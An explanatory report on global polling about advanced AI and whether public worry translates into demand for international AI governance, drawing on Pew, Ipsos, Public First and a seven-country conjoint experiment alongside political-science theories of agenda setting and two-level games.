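# Public awareness of advanced AI and the demand for international governance

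## What is the claimed link between public awareness and global AI rules?

Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to build next. International governance of AI means rules, bodies or agreements that bind or guide more than one state. People now know about advanced AI, and many fear it. Campaigners, scientists, company heads and some governments treat this fear as a demand that states act together. Political scientists have studied links of this kind for decades, mostly on other issues, and have often found them weaker than advocates assume.

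On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies, asked the UN Security Council to set safeguards on AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A day earlier, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans polled thought AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm to society. That week, neither public concern nor the executives' request persuaded the US government, whose consent matters most. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

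The argument that public fear will lead to global rules has several steps. People hear of advanced AI and see that their own government cannot deal with its effects alone, because those effects cross borders. They worry, and they come to want international rules. Organised groups take this demand to governments, which then consider particular designs, such as an inspection agency or a ban treaty. Advocates often mention only the first and last steps, but any step can fail.

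People can be aware of AI without seeing it as an international issue. Reuters reported that before the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI data centres were causing concern about noise and other effects on nearby communities, which local governments can take up on their own. Hearing more about AI also doesn't always make people worry more. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later put those figures at 61% and 44%. Concern among conservatives barely changed, even though they lived through the same years of AI news as liberals.

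People can also worry about AI without preferring international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, with 14,239 people in seven countries. American respondents clearly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international ones. People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg instead connect a stronger preference for international rules with a general belief in solving global problems jointly, even if that means giving up some sovereignty. People may hold that belief for reasons unrelated to AI.

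A public that wants a policy may do nothing to get it. For decades, most Western Europeans went along with European integration without organising to demand more of it. When groups do press a government, its officials may decline, as Kratsios did.

### Awareness, worry, support, salience and pressure

Public awareness is how many people have heard of advanced AI and see that its effects cross borders. Worry is the expectation of harm from it. Support is agreement with a policy when an interviewer asks about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. Organised pressure is the pressure groups put on governments through lobbying, petitions, testimony or protest, and opinion polls don't measure it. The demand for international governance combines public support for it with organised pressure to create it.

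Awareness of AI, belief that it is doing harm and support for slowing it down can differ widely in a single sample. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, and 55% thought slowing it down would be a good thing. More people favoured a slowdown than saw a negative impact, so neither figure can substitute for the other. Reuters reported no question on how AI ranked against prices or health care, and none on international rules. On the closest question to that, respondents chose between developing AI safely and keeping the American lead over other countries, and 73% chose safety. Someone who chose safety could still want only Congress to write the rules.

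The wording of a poll question can hide the same gap. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails. The pollsters did not ask about a treaty, so the 91% does not measure support for one.

Salience needs the most care because it determines whether the rest has any political force. Oppermann and Viehrig (2008), in *Issue Salience and the Domestic Legitimacy Demands of European Integration*, note that voters can punish a government only over policies they have noticed. They found that most polls on European integration ask whether people approve, but not whether they are paying attention. They consider the best measure to be a question about which issues matter most overall. They add that salience can change widely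 while the underlying attitudes hardly move, since it depends on media coverage and on whether politicians are openly arguing about the subject. A rise or fall in attention to AI therefore doesn't prove that anyone has changed their mind.

### What states can agree to

People who tell a pollster that they want "international rules" may mean different things, such as a treaty or a non-binding declaration. A treaty is a written agreement that states accept as binding under international law. Negotiators draft it, governments sign it, and most states must then ratify it by their own procedures before it binds them, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A non-binding declaration is a statement of shared aims. Governments can agree on one quickly because a state that ignores it breaks no law, though its reputation may suffer. The Universal Declaration of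 Human Rights of 1948 began as a non-binding declaration, and states later wrote much of its content into treaties.

An international agency is a standing organisation with a staff, a budget and a task set by its member states. Some agencies only gather evidence or give advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, also sends inspectors to nuclear sites, where they count nuclear material and fit seals and cameras. This is a form of verification, which means checking that states keep an agreement. Governments also verify compliance by watching one another by satellite. A treaty can be binding without an inspectorate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, have had to rely largely on trust and their own intelligence services. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and for ways to verify what AI models can do. States could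 put these into a treaty, assign them to an agency or merely endorse them in a declaration.

### Four ideas from political science

In a 1984 book drawing on interviews in and around the US federal government, the American political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the agenda (the problems governments attend to) from the alternatives (the solutions they consider). According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, he found that public opinion mostly limits what officials think possible and seldom promotes a particular item, while academics, researchers and consultants affect the alternatives more than the agenda. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, explains the rest of the theory, in which problems, proposals and political moods develop separately and an idea gets its chance in the brief "policy windows" when they come together. At the Security Council, AI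 was on the agenda because everyone was discussing it, but the alternatives were unsettled. Britain wanted a single set of global standards and China wanted every country free to choose its own technology, while Altman, quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), asked for international "co-operation". Public alarm may help to start such a discussion without favouring any of these answers. Its influence on the agenda is also limited. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined American debate about AI and found, in Signé's summary, that public attention on social media drew policymakers' attention when people discussed the economics of AI but not when they discussed its ethics. It is an open question whether warnings about human extinction work more like the economic discussion or the ethical one.

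Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in how Americans treat domestic problems. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that something can be done. As they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the status quo, they lose interest for a long period, with occasional revivals. Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly harm only a minority, whose causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that are no longer exciting. AI only partly fits these conditions. Few people have yet suffered badly from it and many use it, which suggests interest will fade, but new systems and incidents keep the subject exciting. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a short burst of alarm could easily end before a treaty is agreed. It may still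 have lasting effects, since Downs observed that institutions founded at the height of attention almost always outlive it. Peters and Hogwood, who tested the theory in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that organisational activity in government peaks with public concern or just after it.

A third idea is that what people at home will accept limits what leaders can agree to abroad. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described each national leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that a leader's constituents would accept in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Suppose that controls on AI run from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), that country A will accept anything up to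 6, and that country B will accept anything from 4 upwards. They can settle between 4 and 6. If B's public hardens and insists on at least 5, the range shrinks to 5 to 6, and B gets a better deal. If it insists on at least 7, no deal is possible unless A's public also becomes more worried and raises its limit. Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus and the United States promised to free its oil prices. He argued that foreign pressure was necessary for both steps, and that it worked only because a faction inside each government already wanted its government to take that step. The model also covers states without free elections, because the people who must approve a deal at home need not be voters. In 1930, for example, they included the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

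A permissive consensus exists when the public allows a policy without pressing for it. Scholars took up the phrase to describe how European governments built their common institutions with little popular involvement. Oppermann and Viehrig explain that a government can rely on such a consensus while an issue's salience is low, but needs voters' explicit endorsement once salience is high. If AI treaties have broad support but low salience, a government is free to sign one or not. Greater salience would take away that freedom, though it might not produce a treaty. Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argued that public preferences became decisive after European integration became an issue in elections and referendums. A "constraining dissensus" followed, in which the public impeded leaders who favoured more integration. Europeans who started paying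 attention did not all want more international authority, and people who start paying attention to AI may not either.

### The view that opinion follows

A rival account holds that states and experts lead and public opinion follows. Early theorists of European integration openly took this view and saw no need to consult the general public. Kingdon's interviews partly support it. The mass media came up as important in only 26% of them, and mostly reported what government was already doing. Oppermann and Viehrig allow for influence in both directions, since politicians argue over issues they think voters care about, and political disputes draw voters' attention to an issue.

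The events of September 2026 fit the rival account fairly well. The 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had been following news of AI companies asking for slower development and closer oversight. In the same weeks, a researcher who feared for humanity's survival resigned from Anthropic, and the resignation was widely reported. Much of what the public knew therefore came from inside the industry. If fear of AI has spread mainly in this way, the public fear that company heads and researchers cite as a separate reason for global rules is partly a result of their own statements.

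Public opinion does not follow governments on everything. US policy stresses innovation, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans prefer safety. American opinion is closer to US policy on the choice between national and international rules. Of the seven publics surveyed, only the American and the Chinese did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg relate this to both countries' position as the dominant AI powers, much as attitudes to trade tend to reflect a nation's competitive position. Citizens of both countries may instead have picked up the idea of an AI race from their leaders. A survey from a single month cannot show which explanation is right, because that requires evidence on whether opinion moved before or after governments did.

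## How much do people worldwide know and worry about advanced AI?

Most adults in the countries surveyed have heard of AI, and more people are mainly worried about it than mainly excited. Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general and its place in daily life, so there is much less evidence on how people see advanced AI or its effects across borders.

### Who has heard of AI

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has made one of the most careful comparisons. It surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). In the median country (the middle one when all 25 are ranked), 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all.

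The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI tended to be higher in richer countries, at 53% in Japan and 12% in Kenya. Its correlation with GDP per person was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Awareness also varied with age and internet use. In Poland, 68% of people who are online almost constantly had heard a lot, compared with 26% of those online less often.

Far fewer people use AI than have heard of it. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones. Many people who have heard of AI therefore probably know about it only from the news or other people.

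Pew also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally both. People are only slightly more worried in countries where they have heard more about AI. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between hearing a lot and being mainly concerned is about 0.36. The figures below, from Poushter and colleagues, are percentages of all adults in eight of the countries.

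| Country | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 11 | 28 | 16 |
| United States | 47 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Greece | 34 | 17 | 47 | 10 |
| Brazil | 22 | 30 | 48 | 10 |
| South Korea | 21 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 43 | 32 | 14 |
| India | 14 | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Kenya | 12 | 49 | 31 | 17 |

Brazilians had heard much less about AI than Americans but were almost as worried. Within many countries, the people who have heard the most about AI are more enthusiastic about it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Young Greeks were over three times as likely as Greeks aged 50 and over to have heard a lot, and less than a third as likely to be mainly concerned. This may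 be because young, well-connected people both follow technology and like it, rather than because information reassures people. Still, a country won't necessarily become more worried as more of its people hear about AI.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from the AI Monitor, a yearly international survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. The share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for the 2025 survey. The list of countries has changed over time, which could explain part of the jump.

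It probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because Pew found one of similar size in the United States alone. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, through the latest reading in June 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the 38% reading, so the launch did not alarm Americans straight away. Concern rose over the following months, when millions of people tried chatbots and leading researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Neither series can separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of the warnings.

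The plateau since then is striking because AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. Either most people didn't notice the improvement or it didn't change how they felt. The American average also combines opposite trends by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

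In the Ipsos series, the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, while nervousness also rose. People can be nervous about AI and still want more of it, so widespread worry does not show that the public wants governments to hold AI back.

### Hopeful and wary regions

Southeast Asians are among the most hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI reports that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and that more of them are excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans are generally less excited and more nervous. But moods can change quickly. In India, the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country surveyed.

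The British research firm Public First found a similar division in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. According to GZERO Media (2026), Americans and Canadians were the most negative about what AI would do to society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The article links pessimism in rich countries to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and optimism elsewhere to hopes of economic growth. Rich countries also differ from one another. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with five Western European countries.

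Some of these national results depend heavily on the question and the sample. Brazilians were among the most optimistic in Public First's poll, which asked about society, and among the most concerned in Pew's, which asked about daily life. Indonesians look very enthusiastic in the Ipsos survey, but when Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face, 43% had heard nothing about AI, and over twice as many were mainly concerned as mainly excited. Ipsos interviews people mostly online, where it reaches the Indonesians most likely to use AI and like it. The contrast between hopeful Southeast Asians and wary Westerners is therefore probably sharper among internet users than among whole populations.

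Public First also came closest to measuring the salience of AI internationally. Slightly more than one in three respondents counted AI development among their main worries for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries. Common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI "taking control". This is good evidence that fear of advanced AI is not confined to the United States, but weaker evidence that AI would affect how people vote, because respondents could name several concerns and were thinking about the years ahead.

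### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew asked people how far they trusted four authorities to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Ipsos asked a similar question about governments regulating AI responsibly, and an average of 54% trusted them to do so. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%). Pew's figure for Americans' trust in their own country was higher, at 44%, so the level depends on the wording and the sample.

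People outside the United States and China tend to distrust the two governments with the most power over advanced AI and cannot vote either one out, which could be a reason to want international rules. But Poushter and colleagues found that trust in the EU, the United States and China as regulators closely follows people's general view of each, so someone who distrusts China on AI may simply dislike China. The EU was the only international body on Pew's list, so the survey did not measure trust in the United Nations or in a new AI agency.

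### The American polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several warnings from inside the AI industry drew wide attention in the United States, and pollsters responded with a burst of surveys. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported another September poll, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

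In a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Company heads have also issued warnings, but 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

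The Quinnipiac poll doesn't settle whether the events of September changed what Americans think of AI or only how much attention they paid to it. In the poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The pollsters described this as little changed from March, which suggests that opinion held steady while news coverage increased. But this question is a poor test of the September warnings, which were about systems escaping human control. A person could become much more afraid of that without expecting AI to do more harm in daily life. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question on human survival, so the 73% cannot show whether that fear grew.

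Other polls do point to a change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reports that concern is increasing and that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same month also found anxiety at a new high.

American opinion had begun to worsen earlier. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports Public First's yearly results for the United States. In 2025, 40% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 36% thought it would make it worse. By June 2026, the figures were 31% and 40%. Optimism fell more than pessimism rose, which may be why Pew, whose question found few enthusiasts to begin with, recorded so little change. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*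 (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published this on 15 September, before Altman and Amodei spoke at the Security Council.

On this evidence, September probably raised attention to AI more than it changed general opinion of it, and it may have made people take the gravest risks more seriously. To settle the matter, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after September. They would need to measure both attention, by asking how much people had recently heard about AI or which issue mattered most to them, and judgement, by asking about a specific danger such as loss of control. If people judged the danger more serious and still did so months later, they had changed their minds, but if only their attention rose and then fell, the alarm was a passing news story. Pew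 surveys a standing panel and has readings from June 2026, so it could make part of this comparison.

AI received more attention, but it was not among American voters' top priorities. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran mattered most to them.

### Awareness of AI's worldwide reach

People who have heard a lot about AI may have heard only about its products, not about effects that cross borders. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Familiarity with today's chatbots also gives people little idea of what may come next. In forecasts that the Stanford report cites,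 the American public and AI experts agreed about future AI capabilities in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress.

No large survey has directly measured whether people understand that AI's effects cross borders, though a few American questions come close. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that in June 2026, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 25% were not sure. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 78% of 1,330 US citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Respondents judged AI's likely effect in seven areas, and US-China relations came last, with only 5% expecting a positive effect. Many Americans evidently connect AI with world affairs, but these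 questions about inequality and rivalry don't show whether they think that an AI accident abroad could harm them, or that their own government would be unable to prevent it.

Opinions on the international side of AI also seem loosely held. In Public First's poll, just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI power. In the same month, Pew found that only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% rated them equal and 33% were not sure. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but people with settled views would not have given such different answers.

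People who do see AI as crossing borders may want more national control as a result. Over three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

### Where the data are thin

The Pew, Ipsos and Public First surveys covered no countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. Nigeria, Kenya and India stand in for poorer countries, and even there the samples can be unrepresentative. The Stanford report describes an online survey by the University of Melbourne in which over 80% of Nigerian employees said they regularly used AI at work. The respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated, and employees are only part of the population.

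Face-to-face interviews reach people who are offline, but many of them have no opinion of AI to report. Pew found that nearly half of Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing about AI, yet only about 9% gave no answer when asked how its growing use made them feel. At least four in ten Kenyans therefore expressed a feeling about something they said they had never heard of. In India, about a quarter gave no answer. International averages of worry combine such first impressions with the considered views of people who follow the subject closely.

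Gallup's 2026 World Poll should improve on this. It covers more than 140 countries. Interviewers first ask whether people have heard of AI, and skip the later questions if they have not. Lau and Nugroho note that there will be no standardised global data on how people think about AI until the poll is complete. In 2025, Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* similarly criticised the lack of surveys that follow opinion over time.

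China is the most important gap in the polling. Pew and Public First did not poll there. Ipsos did, and Stanford HAI ranks China with Indonesia as the countries most excited about AI, but it gives no Chinese figure for trust in the government to regulate AI. The Chinese government promotes AI and censors criticism of its policies, so people with doubts may hide them from a pollster. It is probably safer for them to admit being nervous about a product than distrusting officials. Researchers sometimes get around such caution with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Their answers are compared with those of a second group, whose list leaves out the sensitive statement. None of these pollsters reports using this method, so caution could partly explain the enthusiasm for AI they found in China.

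## Do people want international rules rather than national ones?

Most pollsters don't ask people to choose between national and international rules for AI. Someone who supports a global AI watchdog in a poll might have supported a national one too. Researchers have to offer both at once to learn which kind people prefer. Few have done this, though Lundgren and Tallberg did in a conjoint experiment.

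### How a conjoint experiment works

A direct question also doesn't show how much people care about international cooperation, because they can easily approve of it when they have no alternatives to consider. A conjoint experiment addresses this by making people choose between whole proposals, each better in some ways and worse in others.

Researchers break a policy down into features and list the values each feature can take. A computer then builds proposals by choosing a value for each feature at random. Respondents see two proposals side by side, pick the one they prefer, and repeat this with other pairs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that this random assignment lets researchers measure causal effects. Proposals for international rules and proposals for national ones will be alike, on average, in every other respect, so if people pick the international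 proposals more often, they must be responding to whether the rules are international.

Researchers summarize the choices with two measures. The marginal mean of a value is the share of proposals with that value that respondents picked, which is 50% if nobody cares about the feature. The average marginal component effect is the change in a proposal's chance of being picked when one value replaces another, averaged over all combinations of the other features, following the definition in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). When a feature has only two values, the effect is the difference between their marginal means.

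Lundgren and Tallberg varied three features of their proposals. The objective was either people's safety or technological innovation, the rule-makers were either governments or technology firms, and the rules applied at either the national or the international level. A respondent might have to choose between letting governments write national safety rules and letting technology firms write international rules that promote innovation. Someone who prefers the governments' proposal may like its objective, its rule-makers or its national scope, and we can't tell which from a single choice. Thousands of random pairs make it possible to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

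The survey ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, for a total of about 128,000 choices. They also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Before starting, they read that each country would set national rules for itself, while many countries would agree on international ones. The researchers didn't say which countries would take part, what the rules would cost or how anyone would enforce them.

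### A small preference for international rules

In the pooled sample, respondents picked international proposals 2.9 percentage points more often than national ones. They preferred governments to technology firms by nearly the same margin. Their preference for safety proposals over innovation proposals was about four times as large, at 12.5 points.

Both gaps look smaller than the underlying split in opinion, because in many pairs the two proposals had the same objective or the same level, so respondents had nothing to choose between on that feature. Suppose the computer had set each feature by a separate coin toss. Half of all pairs would then have matched on objective. In those pairs, safety proposals would win exactly half the time, and so would innovation proposals, because one proposal in each pair wins and the other loses. The overall gap would therefore be half the gap in the remaining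 pairs, where one proposal offered safety and the other innovation. An overall gap of 12.5 points would mean a gap of 25 points in those pairs, with 62.5% choosing safety and 37.5% choosing innovation.

The survey software chose each proposal's features at random, except that it never paired two identical proposals. Three features with two values each make eight possible proposals, so each could appear beside seven others, three of which shared its objective. Pairs therefore matched on any given feature three-sevenths of the time, which agrees with the 43% that Lundgren and Tallberg report. The gap becomes 4/7 × (2p − 1), and p is 61% for safety. The same calculation gives 53% for international rules and 47% for national ones.

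The 53 to 47 split between international and national rules is small. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first in the pair 56% of the time, so the order of the proposals affected their choices more than whether the rules were national or international. This didn't bias the comparison, because both kinds of proposal came first equally often. When the effects are combined, a proposal for governments to make international safety rules would win about 59% of its contests, and the national version about 56%. A proposal for governments to make international rules to promote innovation would win only 47%. On average, people would rather have national rules aimed at safety than international rules aimed at innovation.

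In the ratings, even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint of the scale, and international rules scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones. Most people who prefer one could probably accept the other. In Putnam's terms, both kinds of rule seem to fall within what these publics would accept at home, so a government would have room to negotiate an international agreement. But this preference alone would put little pressure on it to do so.

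The countries are divided, which the pooled figures don't show. The table shows Lundgren and Tallberg's results by country, with gaps in percentage points. The last column converts the gap between international and national rules into the share of people who chose international rules when a pair offered both.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national | Chose international |
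|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 | 56% |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 | 55% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 | 54% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 | 53% |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 | 46% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 53% |

The American gap between support for international and national rules is well within the margin of error. The Chinese preference for national rules is about as large as the German preference for international ones. Most of the differences among the five countries that favour international rules are too small to rank those countries with confidence.

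Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, and had by far the strongest preference for governments over firms. But they wanted the rules to be Chinese rather than international. A poll that asked only whether AI needs rules would have ranked China first in support for regulation without revealing this preference.

### Military AI

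People preferred international rules most strongly for AI in warfare, where the gap was 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. When a pair offered both levels, about 54% chose international rules for military AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see the effects on other countries most clearly in war. If so, this is some of the best evidence that awareness of cross-border effects, as distinct from fear, makes people want international rules.

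Another possible explanation is the wording of the survey. Before each set of pairs, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The text on warfare mentioned arms races and the international laws of war, which may have prompted some respondents to favor international rules, while the texts on the workplace and policing mentioned nothing international. People are also used to hearing about weapons treaties, and may find international rules more natural for warfare than for hiring or facial recognition. The preference can still be real, but both points weaken the case that people had worked out for themselves which problems cross borders.

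The effect did not extend to the two countries with the most advanced AI. On warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans again had no significant preference.

People seem to have still been forming opinions on the level of governance while they took the survey. The fields appeared in random order, and the gap in favour of international rules was 2.8 points larger in the third field people saw than in the first. Combined with the overall average, this implies a gap of about 2 points in the first field and about 5 in the third. The preference for safety did not change significantly. People may have arrived with a view on safety but had to form one on international rules, though tiredness could also have affected their choices.

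### Does fear of AI make people want international rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents beforehand whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, so they can test more directly than most whether worry leads people to want international rules. They compared respondents who leaned towards risk with those who leaned towards opportunity, leaving out those exactly in the middle.

The researchers note in their supplement that perceived risk mainly strengthened the preference for safety, and that views on the level of governance were "less affected". They expected the preference for international rules to depend on the general belief in joint solutions described earlier, which they call internationalism. None of their preregistered hypotheses predicted that worried people would favour such rules. As expected, internationalists had a sizeable preference for international AI rules,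 and people who rejected internationalism had practically none.

As a group, those who rejected internationalism were close to indifferent between national and international rules. The overall split of 53 to 47 therefore looks more like the result of one group with a moderate preference for international rules and another with no preference than of two camps with strong and opposite views.

Other results in the supplement also give no sign that fear of AI leads people toward internationalism. Across all respondents, the correlation between seeing AI as risky and being internationalist was −0.09, so worried people were, if anything, slightly less internationalist. For seeing the consequences of AI as unpredictable, it was −0.12. The researchers also checked whether people valued international rules more when the purpose was safety. If people believed that safety required cooperation, making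 a proposal international should have helped safety proposals more than innovation proposals, but the researchers found no such difference.

The table by country also gives some evidence that worry about AI does not drive the wish for international rules. Britons and Germans cared most about safety but were no keener than Indians or Brazilians on international rules, while Indians had a larger preference for international rules than for safety. However, seven countries are too few to prove anything.

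*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026), which compares surveys from the United States and China, offers a similar hint. In both countries, people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival country least. Those who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation reported more trust in many kinds of actors, including the rival. Campaigners who rely on fear may therefore be reaching people who want AI under control but distrust most of the bodies that might control it.

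This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of general worry, but fear could still matter in two ways. The data come from a single month, so they can't show how people's views change when they become more frightened. The survey also covered workplaces, policing and war, not the loss of control over advanced AI. Someone who fears that a system built abroad could escape and harm people everywhere has more reason to doubt that national rules are enough than someone who fears for a job or for privacy. A better test would describe such a cross-border danger to a random half of the respondents and an equally serious domestic one to the other half, then compare how often each half chose international rules.

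### Who should run the most capable systems?

A survey from RAND, an American research organisation, seems at first to contradict this. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) questioned 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Unlike most pollsters, they asked specifically about AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee such systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10.

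The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership or a multinational partnership. They could also answer that no oversight was necessary, or "none of the above". More than half of those who picked a substantive option chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are open to collaborative and international oversight.

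Only the multinational partnership is international. An American company and an American agency could form a public-private partnership without involving another country, so the combined figure is a poor measure of support for international governance. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of giving no opinion, but people could equally have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list. Either way, nearly everyone agreed that someone should oversee powerful AI, but they did not agree on who.

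The question also concerned who should "manage and operate" AI, which is different from regulating it. An inspection agency would check the systems that companies and governments build. An international body that operated the most powerful systems would be more like CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost of its machines. People could easily want one kind of body and not the other.

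A regression estimated how each characteristic of a person relates to their answer while holding the others constant. Each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", which is the baseline because it is the only answer without coefficients of its own. The 23% comes from the coefficient of 0.208, which is a change in the logarithm of the odds, and e to the power of 0.208 is about 1.23. Between a rating of 6 and a rating of 10, the odds would rise about 2.3 times. If people who gave a 6 split evenly between the two answers, otherwise similar people who gave a 10 would split about 70 to 30 in favor of the partnership.

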